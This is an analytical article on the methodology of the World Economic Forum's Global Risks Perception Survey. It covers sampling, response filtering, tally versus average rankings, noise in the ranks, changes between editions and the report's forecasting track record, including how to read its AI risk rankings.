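# How the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Perception Survey ranks risks, and how to read its AI rankings

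## What the survey is and who answers it

The World Economic Forum is a foundation based near Geneva, best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Every January it publishes the Global Risks Report, which ranks dangers to the world and discusses a few at length. The 2026 edition, the 21st, came out on 14 January 2026, five days before the Davos meeting opened.

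The rankings come from a yearly opinion survey, the Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS). People debating AI often cite two of the risks on its list, "Misinformation and disinformation" and "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", usually as evidence of what experts fear. The strength of that evidence depends first on who these experts are and how the Forum found them.

*The Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026) defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". The definition doesn't quantify "significant" or set a minimum probability, so both an unlikely catastrophe and a near-certain slowdown in growth can qualify. Under the earlier definition in *The Global Risks Report 2021* (World Economic Forum, 2021), harm to "several countries or industries" within ten years was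 enough. Respondents to the latest survey worked from a fixed list of 33 risks in five categories: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological.

Saadia Zahidi, a managing director of the Forum and head of its Centre for the New Economy and Society, signed the preface to the 2026 edition and presented the results to the press. Journalists sometimes credit the whole report to her, as Insurance Journal (2026) did in calling it "her report". In the acknowledgements, the World Economic Forum lists her as one of three contributors, with Mark Elsner, its head of global risks, and Grace Atkinson, an insights specialist. In the preface, Zahidi names Elsner and Atkinson as the core team that developed the report. The ranks are calculated from the respondents' answers, and the published method has no step at which anyone moves a risk up or down. The Forum does have influence through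 its choice of which risks to list and how to define them. Zahidi writes in the preface that the report "does not offer predictions", but in the press release she makes a stronger claim, calling it "an early warning system" (World Economic Forum, 2026).

### Three inputs, one of which produces the global rankings

The GRPS ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025 and supplied every global ranking in the 2026 edition. The Forum also drew on two other sources of opinion, which readers easily confuse with the GRPS.

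Between March and June 2025, over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies picked the biggest threats to their own country for the Executive Opinion Survey (EOS). Its results are national lists of top risks. The EOS had more than eight times as many respondents as the GRPS, but they had no part in ranking risks for the world as a whole.

The other is a round of private interviews and thematic workshops, held from May to November 2025, in which the Forum gathered contributions from 161 people, including the report's advisory board and a group of chief risk officers from large companies and international organizations. Their views shaped the written analysis, such as the chapter on AI. The press release makes the distinction a little less clear by listing the GRPS, the advisory board and several other Forum communities together as sources of the report's insights. Members of those bodies may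 well have filled in the questionnaire too, in which case their answers counted like anyone else's, but what they said in interviews could not change the scores.

Respondents to the 2026 edition answered in the late summer of 2025, which matters for anyone quoting its rankings later. As Insurance Journal pointed out, this was before the trade talks between the American and Chinese presidents in October 2025 and the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026. The AI rankings likewise reflect what respondents thought of AI then.

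### How the Forum reaches respondents

The Forum says the GRPS draws on the expertise of its own extensive network of decision-makers and thought leaders, so its respondents are not a random sample. Earlier editions were more specific. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) named the Forum's communities, including the Global Shapers (its network for young people), the professional contacts of advisory board members, and the members of the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body. The 2026 edition has no such list, but its acknowledgements thank the Institute, the Institute's India affiliate and an organization called AcademyGlobal for "support with the GRPS", without explaining what the support was. If the Institute still passes the questionnaire to its members, professional risk managers make up some part of the sample, but the Forum has not published how large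 a part.

Survey researchers would call this a network sample, because the organization reaches people through its own contacts rather than drawing them from a defined population. The 2026 edition therefore lacks two common measures of survey quality.

The Forum publishes how many people answered its survey but not how many it invited, so the response rate, the share of invitees who answered, is unknown. IFLScience's *These are the biggest threats facing the world in 2025* confused the two numbers when it reported that the Forum had sent the previous year's survey to over 900 experts. The Forum kept 909 responses to that survey.

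The GRPS has no margin of error because its respondents are not a random sample from a defined population. For a simple random sample, pollsters usually compute the margin as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of respondents giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. In the 2026 edition, 18% of 1,302 respondents picked "Geoeconomic confrontation" as the risk most likely to bring on a global crisis that year, which would give a margin of about two percentage points either way. That margin would look precise but mean nothing, because the formula measures how far a random sample is likely to differ from the population it was drawn from. Surveying ten thousand people from the same network would not fix this, since the answers would still come only from that network.

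IFLScience described the survey as having a "self-selecting bias" because respondents must already be "in" with the Forum. The Forum and its partners first choose whom to invite, and the people invited then decide whether to respond. Those who already worry about global risks may be more likely to respond, which could raise all the severity ratings without much changing their order. The published data cannot show whether this happens.

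An organization can do better on the first of the two measures with modest effort. Sustainability in the Digital Age's *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* (2021) surveyed scientists about the Forum's own list of risks and invited only groups whose membership was known, so it could report what share of the people contacted had answered. The response rate was 19% at one partner body, the research network Future Earth, 21% at the International Science Council, and 4% at a Canadian observatory on AI and digital technology. These rates are low, and the survey received only 219 complete responses.

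### Who answered

People from business were the largest group of respondents in both the 2026 edition and the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), but they made up well under half each time.

| Type of organization | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 36% | 38% |
| Academia | 19% | 24% |
| Civil society | 13% | 13% |
| Government | 17% | 10% |
| International organizations | 12% | 10% |
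| Other | 4% | 5% |

Government's share of the sample fell between the two editions, and so did the number of respondents from government, from roughly 155 to roughly 130, even though the sample grew by almost 400 people. The number of academics rose from about 170 to about 310.

More than half of the 2026 respondents lived in Europe (37.3%) or Northern America (19.1%). Latin America and the Caribbean followed with 9.8%. Eastern Asia, which includes China, Japan and South Korea, had 6.1%, or about 80 people, and Sub-Saharan Africa had 5.6%. Men made up 59.9% of the sample.

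Most respondents to the 2026 edition were 40 or older: 11% were under 30, 12% were in their thirties, 25% in their forties, 30% in their fifties, 16% in their sixties and 6% were 70 or over. The sample was older than the year before, with the share aged 50 and over rising from 42% in the 2025 edition to 52%.

The 2026 edition does not show respondents' areas of expertise, which would be the most useful breakdown for a reader interested in AI. The Forum says that it calculated this distribution, but the printed profile covers only organization, gender, region and age. The 2025 edition has the same gap. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 20 of the 1,302 respondents work on AI or 400 do. The type of employer is a poor substitute, since an academic may be a computer scientist or a historian, and a business respondent may run a bank's risk department or build AI models. *Climate Action Failure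 Highlighted as Leading Global Risk* (Wynes, 2022) described the expertise of GRPS respondents as concentrated in business and economics, citing the Forum's 2021 edition. The Forum ran that survey in the autumn of 2020, and the make-up of the sample can shift a good deal even in a single year, so this is at most a hint about the present respondents.

### From responses received to answers counted

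The Forum received 1,564 responses for the 2026 edition and kept 1,302 of them. It kept a response only if the respondent spent at least two minutes on the survey and answered at least one question that was not about their own background. It also removed duplicates by looking for repeat submissions from the same browser and for unfinished responses whose IP address and personal details matched those of a finished one.

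These filters catch empty, hurried and repeated submissions, but they don't test knowledge, and the minimum time is lenient. Rating all 33 risks over both the two-year and ten-year horizons takes 66 judgements, so someone who made them in two minutes would have spent less than two seconds on each.

The number of participants falls from one part of the questionnaire to the next. All 1,302 answered the one-year question, which asks for a single choice. Of these, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk, and 738 answered the governance questions, which asked which approaches (treaties, regulation, research and so on) could best reduce the risks. The 2025 edition and the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) show the same pattern.

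| Edition | Received | Kept | Rated at least one risk's severity | Answered on governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,852 | 1,490 | 1,312 | 952 |
| 2025 | 1,112 | 909 | 780 | 461 |
| 2026 | 1,564 | 1,302 | 1,105 | 738 |

Fatigue probably explains some of the decline, but the governance figure is also lower because the Forum asked those questions only about risks that a respondent had scored 6 or 7, the top two scores, over ten years. Anyone who had given no such score had no governance questions to answer. In the 2026 edition, 928 people still gave their general outlook for the world, compared with 738 who answered the governance questions.

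For the AI entries, the severity column matters most. The "over 1,300 experts" in the Forum's publicity is correct for the one-year question, but at most 1,105 people contributed to the two-year and ten-year rankings. That number includes anyone who rated even one risk over one period. The Forum does not say in its account of its method how many people rated "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", and the number could be lower.

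The sample size also varies from year to year, falling by 39% between the 2024 and 2025 editions and then rising by 43%. The Forum does not present the GRPS as a panel, in which the same people answer each time, and does not report in its descriptions of the method how many people took part more than once. A risk may therefore rise or fall between editions because some respondents changed their minds or because different people answered.

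### Every respondent counts once

For each ranking, the Forum takes a simple count or average of the answers and describes no weighting by region, profession or expertise. Each group therefore influences the result in proportion to its share of respondents, and business has the largest share, at 38%.

The mix of respondents can change the ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose only business and government respondents take part. Everyone in business gives risk A a 6 and risk B a 5, while everyone in government gives A a 4 and B a 7. With 36 business respondents and 17 from government, the proportions of the 2025 edition, A averages 5.36 and B averages 5.64, so B ranks first. With 38 and 10, the proportions of the 2026 edition, A averages 5.58 and B averages 5.42, so A ranks first. The order changes because a smaller share of respondents comes from government, even though nobody has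 changed their opinion.

Real groups seldom disagree as neatly as in this example, and where they agree, the mix of respondents makes no difference. The example still shows why a shift of one or two places between editions is weak evidence that respondents have changed their minds, especially among risks with nearly equal averages.

The mix of respondents would be hard to correct by weighting. A national pollster with too few young people in a sample can give each of them more weight, because a census shows how many there should be. There is no census of "global leaders and experts", so nobody can say whether the right share for business is 38% or 20%. Counting everyone equally is at least transparent, but it gives a machine-learning researcher and a commodity trader the same influence on the ranking of "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies".

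## How answers become one-year, two-year and ten-year rankings

The Forum counts every respondent equally, so a ranking depends on what it asks and how it combines the answers. It ranks risks for the coming year by counting answers to one question, and for the two-year and ten-year horizons by averaging answers to another.

For the 2026 edition's one-year question, the World Economic Forum asked respondents to select the "one risk that you believe is most likely to present a material crisis", meaning a crisis "on a global scale in 2026". They chose from the list of 33 risks, and the rank comes from a tally:

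*share of a risk = respondents who chose it ÷ respondents who answered*

The risk with the largest share ranks first. For the longer horizons, respondents had to "estimate the likely impact (severity) of the following risks", once over two years and once over ten. They gave each risk a whole number from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity), and the Forum took a simple average for each period:

*severity score = sum of the ratings a risk received ÷ number of ratings it received*

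The two-year and ten-year rankings list the risks by average severity score, from highest to lowest. Respondents who skip a risk don't affect its average.

### A tally and an average can disagree

The two methods can rank risks differently even when they draw on the same opinions. Suppose ten people rate three risks, and each person's one-year choice is the risk they rated highest.

| Respondents | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C | One-year choice |
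|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people | 7 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 3 people | 2 | 6 | 5 | B |
| 3 people | 2 | 5 | 6 | C |
| Result | average 4.0 | average 5.3 | average 4.9 | A 4, B 3, C 3 |

Risk A comes first in the tally because four people fear it most, but last in the average because the other six hardly worry about it. The tally counts only first choices, so it doesn't reflect that everyone worries about Risk B.

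With 33 options, the votes spread much more thinly. In the 2026 edition, 18% of respondents chose the top risk, "Geoeconomic confrontation". Sixteen of the 33 risks each drew about 1% or less, which is fewer than 20 people, so a handful of different answers would have reordered the lower half of the ranking.

The two lists rank some risks very differently. "Online harms", which includes cyber-bullying and online child sexual abuse, came 32nd in the one-year tally and 12th in the two-year average. "Pollution" came 24th and 9th. Few respondents think either is the most likely source of a global crisis this year, but many rate them as fairly serious. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 8th in the tally but only 30th in the average. The arithmetic can't explain all of these differences, because respondents also answer different questions. They choose the most likely crisis for the one-year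 list and rate how severe each risk is for the two-year list.

### What "severity" measures

The phrase "likely impact (severity)" has at least two reasonable meanings. A respondent could rate the harm a risk would do if it happened, or could weight that harm by the chance of its happening:

*chance-weighted harm = probability × harm if it happens*

The choice can reverse the order of two risks. For example, one event might have a 1% chance of happening within two years and cost the world $10 trillion if it did, while another has a 90% chance and would cost $1 trillion. The first is ten times worse if ranked by harm if it happens, but the second is nine times worse when harm is weighted by probability, at $0.9 trillion against $0.1 trillion.

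The World Economic Forum's guidance doesn't settle which meaning applies. It tells respondents that severity should take in the impact on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide, but doesn't mention probability. This makes little difference for many entries, such as inequality and pollution, which already exist and so have a probability close to one. The two meanings differ more for rare, violent events.

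Only the two ends of the scale have labels, and the Forum doesn't tie any score to a number of deaths or an amount of lost output. Two people who expect the same damage may therefore score it 4 and 6. The scale also stops at 7, so someone who gives a severe recession a 7 can't give a higher score to a catastrophe a hundred times worse.

The 2026 results suggest that respondents took the question to include how likely a risk is. "Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards" ranked 28th over two years, below "Inflation" (21st) and "Online harms" (12th). The World Economic Forum published averages of 3.69 for the risk in 22nd place and 3.50 for the one in 30th, so the weapons entry must have scored between them, below the scale's midpoint of 4. It's hard to believe that over a thousand people think a release of nuclear or biological weapons would do less harm than cyber-bullying, so they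 probably marked the entry down because they thought such a release unlikely by 2028.

This is an inference, since the published results don't show how respondents read the wording. Some may instead have had a contained accident in mind, because the entry's definition includes accidents at laboratories and chemical plants. But three other pieces of evidence also suggest that likelihood affects the scores.

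The 2020 edition used an older version of the survey. As IISD's *Environmental Hazards Feature in 2020 Global Risk Report* describes, respondents rated the likelihood of each risk over the next decade and, separately, how severe its impact would be if it occurred. Sustainable Business Network's *Report top global risks are all environmental* lists the top five on each measure. With likelihood rated separately, respondents ranked "weapons of mass destruction" second by impact, even though it didn't make the top five by likelihood.

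The weapons entry also climbs from 28th over two years to 20th over ten. A nuclear strike would do much the same damage in either period, but the chance of one is greater over a longer period. One reason the World Economic Forum suggests for the AI entry's low two-year rank is that respondents see those risks as "still relatively distant". How distant a risk is affects whether it will happen within two years much more than how bad it would be.

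If respondents do factor likelihood into their severity scores, they probably do so to different degrees, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. A low two-year rank may mean that respondents think a risk would do little harm, or that they think it would do great harm but is unlikely to happen within two years.

### How much of a rank is noise

Even with a clear question, the averages would shift a little depending on who happened to answer. A rough calculation shows how much this affects the ranks.

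Suppose ratings of each risk have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, meaning that a typical respondent lies about a point and a half from the average. Suppose too that 1,105 people rate both of the risks under comparison, and that their two ratings have a correlation of 0.3, since people who score one risk high tend to score others high. For each person, the gap between the two ratings then has a standard deviation of

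*√(1.5² + 1.5² − 2 × 0.3 × 1.5 × 1.5) = √3.15 ≈ 1.77*

Dividing by the square root of 1,105 gives a standard error of about 0.053 for the difference between the two averages. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% range of about plus or minus 0.105.

The standard deviation and the correlation are both assumptions. The standard deviation looks about right, because the World Economic Forum printed the share of respondents who gave each score for six risks, and the two-year shares imply standard deviations of roughly 1.4 to 1.5. The correlation is more of a guess. With no correlation the range would be about 0.125, and with a correlation of 0.6 it would be about 0.08. Fewer than 1,105 people may have rated a given pair, and with 700 raters the range would be about 0.13.

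Like the pollsters' margin of error, these formulas apply only loosely to a network sample. They show roughly how much the averages might have differed if another group of similar people from the same network had answered.

In the two-year ranking, the average gap between neighbouring risks is smaller than the noise of 0.105. On the Forum's plot of severity scores, the two-year averages run from roughly 5.0 to roughly 2.7, or about 0.07 for each of the 32 gaps between the 33 risks. Most of the risks are even closer together, because the bottom few lie well below the rest. The averages that the Forum printed for four of the ranks show how the gaps shrink.

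| Part of the two-year list | Averages at its two ends | Typical gap between neighbours | Places covered by 0.105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd to 11th | 4.65 and 4.09 | 0.07 | 1 to 2 |
| 11th to 22nd | 4.09 and 3.69 | 0.04 | about 3 |
| 22nd to 30th | 3.69 and 3.50 | 0.02 | about 4 |

So a reader can safely say that the 3rd risk scored higher than the 22nd, but not that the 24th scored meaningfully higher than the 26th. Even the order of the weapons entry and inflation is not very certain, because they are seven places apart in a part of the ranking where scores are close together. The argument about likelihood still holds, because it depends on how low the weapons entry scored, not on exactly which risks ranked above it.

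The Forum also publishes top tens by age and type of organization, and these are much noisier. The same formula gives a range of plus or minus 0.31 for the 124 government respondents in the 2026 sample, and plus or minus 0.40 for the 77 respondents aged 70 or over. A difference of a few places between, say, government and academia could easily be due to chance.

Changes from one year to the next are also noisier, because both years' averages contain error. With 780 raters for the 2025 edition and 1,105 for 2026, chance could move a single risk's average by about 0.14 in either direction, or around four places in the middle of the list. "Disruptions to critical infrastructure" rose four places, to 22nd. The World Economic Forum took this as a sign of increasing global concern, which it may be, but chance could produce the same rise. The jump of "Geoeconomic confrontation" from ninth to first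 is too large to attribute to chance.

### Why comparisons across editions are fragile

Comparing 2025 with 2026 at least means comparing answers to the same questions. Further back, the questions themselves were different.

In the 2020 edition, respondents rated likelihood and impact on separate scales from 1 to 5. The World Economic Forum labelled the five steps of the impact scale minimal, minor, moderate, severe and catastrophic. These labels didn't come with figures either, but they gave respondents more guidance than a scale labelled only at the ends.

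The 2022 edition dropped ratings. The World Economic Forum asked respondents to choose nine of 37 risks and rank them by potential damage over the next ten years. A first place earned nine points, a second place eight, and so on, and the Forum added up the points. A risk that everyone considered moderately serious, but nobody put in their top nine, would score nothing. The question also asked about a risk's "potential" to do damage instead of its "likely impact", which is closer to asking how much harm the risk would do if it happened.

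Respondents to that edition said when each risk would become a critical threat to the world: within two years, in two to five years, or in five to ten. The short-term list was a count of how many people chose "within two years" for each risk. That edition had no two-year severity rating.

The current rating system began with the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023*, for which respondents scored the severity of 32 risks from 1 to 7 over two and ten years. Respondents to the 2017 edition instead scored likelihood from 1 to 7 and impact from 1 to 5, according to *Global Risks Landscape 2017* by Zurich, an insurance company that was then a partner in the report. A series of severity scores on the current scale therefore can't start before the 2023 edition.

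The one-year question has an even shorter history in its current form.

| Edition | One-year question | Severity question |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | Rank nine of 37 risks over ten years |
| 2023 | Rank five of 14 risks by their impact that year | Rate 32 risks from 1 to 7, over two and ten years |
| 2024 | Choose up to five of 20 risks | Rate 34 risks in the same way |
| 2025 | Choose one of 33 risks | Rate 33 risks in the same way |
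| 2026 | Choose one of 33 risks | Rate 33 risks in the same way |

For the 2024 edition, the World Economic Forum used a separate list of one-year options that didn't match the main list, with entries such as "Tech bubble burst" and "Cost of living crisis". Respondents could choose up to five risks, so they could include lesser worries, which raised every risk's share. A risk that 30% of people included among five choices might be chosen by only 5% if they could pick just one, even if nobody's opinion changed. One-year ranks are comparable only between the 2025 and 2026 editions.

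### When the list itself changes

The Forum also revises the list of risks, and merging or splitting entries can change a risk's rank even when people's level of worry hasn't changed. In a tally, for example, splitting an entry divides its votes. For the 2025 edition, the Forum split "Inequality or lack of economic opportunity" into two entries. In the 2026 one-year tally, these ranked 10th and 11th, with about 3% and 2% of choices. If everyone who chose either one had chosen a combined entry instead, that entry would have had about 5%, level with the risk in sixth place.

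How a change in definition affects a risk's average score depends on what the Forum adds or removes. For example, the 2023 edition listed "Widespread cybercrime and cyber insecurity", which ranked eighth over two years. By the 2024 edition, the Forum had shortened the name to "Cyber insecurity". For 2025 it renamed the risk "Cyber espionage and warfare" and moved cybercrime into an economic entry, "Crime and illicit economic activity (incl. cyber)". For 2026 it restored the name "Cyber insecurity", with a definition that again includes ransomware, data theft and online fraud.

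The 2026 edition presents this last change as a renaming to "update and clarify" the risk. But in the same edition, the crime entry fell 12 places in the two-year ranking and 14 in the ten-year ranking, the largest fall in each. Respondents may have become less worried about organized crime, but it seems at least as likely that the entry fell because it no longer mentioned cybercrime by name. The Forum doesn't raise this possibility when it reports the fall in its discussion of the ten-year results.

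### Testing the Forum's own five-year comparison

The World Economic Forum's article *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (January 2026) compares the new rankings with those of earlier editions. It makes several comparisons with 2022, and the changes described above affect most of them.

The article says environmental risks have slipped in the short term. It contrasts 2022, when extreme weather ranked first over two years and "Climate action failure" third, with 2026, when extreme weather ranked fourth. But the 2022 rankings come from a tally of when risks would become critical, while the 2026 ranking comes from average severity ratings. "Climate action failure" also could not have appeared in the 2026 ranking, because the Forum split it in two for the 2023 edition and removed both halves for 2024, on the grounds that they described failures of governance rather than risks in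 themselves.

The conclusion may still be right, because there is better evidence for it. The 2025 and 2026 editions used the same question and the same scale. Between them, extreme weather fell from second to fourth in the two-year ranking, and the severity scores of all six environmental risks went down. This supports a decline over one year, but not over five, and the two editions surveyed somewhat different groups of respondents.

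The World Economic Forum also reports that technological risks have become more common in the top ten. It counts one in the 2022 short-term list, on cyber insecurity, and two in the 2026 two-year list, "Cyber insecurity" and "Misinformation and disinformation". The increase comes entirely from the misinformation entry, which the Forum added for the 2023 edition as a societal risk and reclassified as technological a year later.

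The comparison is weakest for "Geoeconomic confrontation", which the article describes as having gone from a slow-burning concern to an urgent one. Its evidence is that the risk ranked ninth over ten years in both 2022 and 2023 and now ranks first over two years, which compares ranks from two different time horizons. On the two-year list, the risk ranked third in the 2023 edition (the first to use the current scale), ninth in 2025 and first in 2026. Respondents therefore already treated it as urgent in 2023, then as less urgent, before ranking it first. "Cost-of-living crisis", which topped the two-year list in 2023, is no longer on the list. Its nearest equivalent in 2026 is "Inflation", in 21st place, whose definition includes people who can't maintain their way of life because their purchasing power is falling.

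## Whether the rankings reflect elite opinion or foresight

When "Geoeconomic confrontation" climbs from ninth to first, the danger may have grown, or the Forum's respondents may only have become more worried about it. Anyone who cites the rankings as evidence of danger assumes that the respondents' worries are a good guide to it. Critics doubt this because the respondents belong to a privileged circle whose worries other people may not share, and because major events have taken the respondents by surprise.

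### Putting the same questions to scientists

Asking different people about the same risks is one way to check for elite bias. *Too Big to Ignore* (Garschagen, Wood and colleagues, 2020) compares ratings from over 1,000 respondents to the 2020 edition of the Forum's survey with ratings from more than 220 global change scientists surveyed by Future Earth. Both groups rated 30 risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact over ten years.

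A quarter of the Forum's respondents were experts in economics, 13% in technology and 9% in the environment, while natural and social scientists made up 60% of the Future Earth sample. Despite these differences, both groups ranked climate change, extreme weather, biodiversity loss and water crises near the top. According to the paper's abstract, they also ranked the five categories in the same order: environmental, societal, geopolitical, technological, economic. According to the main text, however, views on the risks below the environmental ones were mixed, and the scientists ranked societal risks higher.

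The scientists gave higher likelihoods overall, and this comparison is fairly sound because both surveys used the same likelihood scale. The impact scales had different labels. The Forum called a 4 "severe" and a 5 "catastrophic", while Future Earth called a 4 "major" and a 5 "severe", so a scientist and a Forum respondent who both expected severe damage would have given different scores. Garschagen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When they counted the scientists' 5s as 4s, the scientists' average impact was still slightly higher than the Forum respondents'.

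The separate analysis of business respondents used the 2019 edition, which had figures for each group. Business respondents rated risks as less likely and lower in impact than the Forum's other respondents did. The gap between business respondents and the scientists was wider, especially for societal, economic and geopolitical risks.

If the gap inside the Forum's sample is similarly uneven, the share of business respondents affects how economic or geopolitical risks rank against environmental ones. This doesn't show that the scientists were right, and Garschagen and colleagues leave open which group's perceptions are more accurate.

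In the follow-up to that study, Wynes and colleagues compared scientists with respondents to the 2021 edition. They used the Forum's wording and scales for 35 risks, which removed the mismatch over impact. Infectious disease rose in both surveys, which took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, but environmental risks still dominated. Both groups saw failure to act on climate change as a leading danger.

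Environmental experts were overrepresented among the scientists, which could have produced this agreement. Wynes and colleagues tested this possibility with a statistical model that included each scientist's field and the income per head of the country they lived in. A scientist's field did not significantly predict how highly they rated environmental risks, but with only 219 complete responses, the model could have missed a modest effect.

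The two studies are good evidence that the high environmental rankings are not peculiar to the Forum's circle. They are weaker evidence about other risks, on which the two groups agreed less.

The Forum's rankings also differ from what chief executives say about their own companies. In an article in The World (2020), Christopher Michaelson, a professor of business ethics who had answered the Forum's survey, compared it with a survey of chief executives by the consultancy PwC. The executives' top three threats that year were overregulation, trade conflicts and uncertain growth, while the Forum's respondents considered extreme weather, failure to act on climate change and natural disasters most likely. But PwC asked about threats to the executives' own businesses, and Michaelson acknowledges that the different questions may have shaped the answers. An executive could think climate change is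 the world's biggest problem and still name regulation as the biggest threat to the company.

### Agreement inside one network

The 2026 results can be cited against the charge of elite bias. The World Economic Forum reports "general alignment" among business, government, academia, civil society and international organizations on the most severe risks over the next two years. All five groups saw "Geoeconomic confrontation" and "Misinformation and disinformation" as key risks, and none put biodiversity loss or natural resource shortages in its top ten. They differed on some risks, such as "Economic downturn", which particularly concerned government and business.

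Business is the largest group, but the groups agree about the top of the ranking, so a smaller share for business would probably change little there. The published top tens aren't enough to tell whether the groups also agree about lower-ranked risks.

Comparing the five groups is a weak test of whether the whole network shares a point of view, because all five come from that network. A government official in it may go to the same meetings and read the same newspapers as an executive, and may have more in common with that executive than with officials elsewhere.

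A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose each group's average rating of a risk has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two groups have a correlation of ρ. Averaging k groups leaves a typical error of

*σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)*

If five groups each have a typical error of σ and their errors are independent (correlation ρ = 0), averaging their answers reduces the error to 0.45σ. If they share most of their sources and assumptions (say, ρ = 0.8), the error falls only to 0.92σ. The groups would then agree closely, but their average would be almost as inaccurate as a single group's answer. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since the published data aren't enough to determine how much error the groups share. Agreement with scientists recruited by other organizations is better evidence of foresight than agreement within the Forum's network, although scientists and executives may follow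 much of the same news.

### What the Forum says about prediction

An unrepresentative group could still be good at foreseeing risks, but the Forum is inconsistent about whether it claims this. In the preface to the 2026 edition, Zahidi disclaims predictions and offers "a range of potential futures". In the press release, she calls the report an early warning system and adds that "none of these risks are a foregone conclusion". The Forum also describes one section of the survey as asking respondents to "predict" how parts of the risk landscape will evolve.

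These statements are partly compatible. A smoke alarm can be useful without predicting when a house will burn down, but only if it sounds more often when there is smoke. Calling something a warning system therefore implies that the dangers it flags are more likely, or more harmful, than those it doesn't. Denying that the future is predetermined doesn't remove that implication, because a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance doesn't think the future is fixed either.

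The word "predict" refers to the survey's questions about the general outlook. One asked which of four descriptions would best fit global politics in ten years, and 68% of respondents chose a "multipolar or fragmented order". This is closer to a forecast than the severity ratings are, but 68% is a share of respondents, not a probability. If every respondent gave a fragmented order a 40% chance and each of the other three options 20%, the published share would be 100%. Likewise, the 18% share for "Geoeconomic confrontation" in the one-year question is not an estimate that it has an 18% chance of causing a crisis.

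### Why nobody can mark a severity score right or wrong

If respondents gave "Infectious diseases" an average severity score of 3.6 for the next two years, roughly its score in the 2026 edition, and a pandemic began 18 months later, nobody could say whether 3.6 had been too low. The World Economic Forum attaches no defined event, threshold of harm or probability to the score, and respondents may disagree about whether "severity" includes likelihood.

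A forecast has all three. Take the statement "A new infectious disease will kill at least one million people by 31 December 2028". Once the date has passed, anyone can check whether it came true and score the probability that a forecaster gave it. A common method is the Brier rule:

*Brier score = (p − outcome)²*

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The last column of the table shows the expected score if the true chance were 20%.

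| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score if the true chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The forecaster who gives the true chance can expect the best score, so the rule rewards honest forecasts over alarmist or complacent ones. But in any single case, a forecaster can still score best by luck, as the one who said 70% does if the disease appears, despite having exaggerated the danger. Telling skill from luck therefore requires averaging scores over many forecasts.

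In principle, someone could test the rankings more loosely by checking whether the higher-ranked risks later did more harm. That would require a common unit for the damage from inequality, a cyberattack and an earthquake. Zahidi's preface presents the report as an aid to "prevention and management", but if a warning led governments to avert a danger, this test would make the warning look like a false alarm.

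### The track record

Without scores, defenders and critics have argued from examples. In Scientific American's *The Future of Global Risk* (2017), Erwann Michel-Kerjan, a risk researcher on the report's advisory board, wrote that the exercise was "not a crystal ball" but had produced "some startling results". He named four of the top five risks in the 2007 edition: a collapse in asset prices, China's "economic landing", a breakdown of critical information infrastructure and a retreat from globalization. The financial crisis followed a year later. China's economy grew 14% in 2007, and in 2017 he expected less than half that rate. For the other two risks, he pointed to routine data breaches and Britain's vote to leave the European Union.

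The financial crisis is the most impressive of these, because it was enormous and came soon after the warning. The others fit their warnings only if the wording is read loosely. Either a slowdown spread over ten years or a sudden crash could count as an "economic landing". A data breach exposes information but often leaves infrastructure working.

Defenders can also point to repeated warnings about pandemics. *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* (Knutson, 2020) reports that pandemics ranked in the top five for impact in the 2007 and 2008 editions. Emilio Granados Franco, the lead author of the 2020 edition, told Knutson that the 2016 edition had warned that Ebola would not be the last pandemic. *Going Viral* (World Economic Forum, 2019), a chapter of the 2019 edition, describes a growing risk of a devastating natural outbreak.

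Critics can reply that the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020) didn't mention COVID-19 when it came out on 15 January 2020, eight days before China locked down Wuhan. Scientists had only just identified the disease, so respondents' ratings of infectious diseases in general seem a fairer test. Respondents recognized that a pandemic could do great harm, ranking infectious diseases tenth out of 30 risks for impact over the next decade, but they rated at least ten other risks, including data theft and asset bubbles, as more likely.

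The war in Ukraine is a similar case. The World Economic Forum ran the survey for *The Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) in September and October 2021, a few months before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. "Interstate conflict" isn't in the report's top ten for severity or in any of its three top tens for when risks would become critical. On the list for the next two years, 14.2% of respondents chose the tenth risk, an asset bubble bursting, so at most 14.2% chose interstate conflict.

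Interstate conflict does rank 28th out of 37 in a full list in that edition. But that list shows which risks respondents thought had worsened most since the pandemic began, so it doesn't measure how much they feared a future war. The written analysis came somewhat closer than the rankings, mentioning military exercises near the Russia-Ukraine border and noting that commodity prices could stay volatile partly because of tensions between Europe and Russia.

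Another complaint came from Martin Sorrell, then head of the advertising group WPP, who said that nobody at the 2014 Davos meeting had predicted the rise of the Islamic State group, the Ebola epidemic, the crisis in Ukraine or the stand-off in Hong Kong. He was criticising the meeting, not the survey. Monck, in *Can the World Economic Forum predict everything?*, replied for the Forum that "we do not make predictions", but also argued that the Forum had featured all of these issues. For example, Iran's foreign minister had warned at Davos about foreign fighters in Syria, and the 2007 and 2008 editions had highlighted pandemics. This defence is weak, because by Monck's count the meeting had nearly 300 sessions, and with that many, someone will have mentioned almost any danger.

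A long list of risks has the same problem. Suppose it contains 30 independent risks, each with a 10% chance of producing a clear crisis within ten years. The chance that at least one does so is

*1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96*

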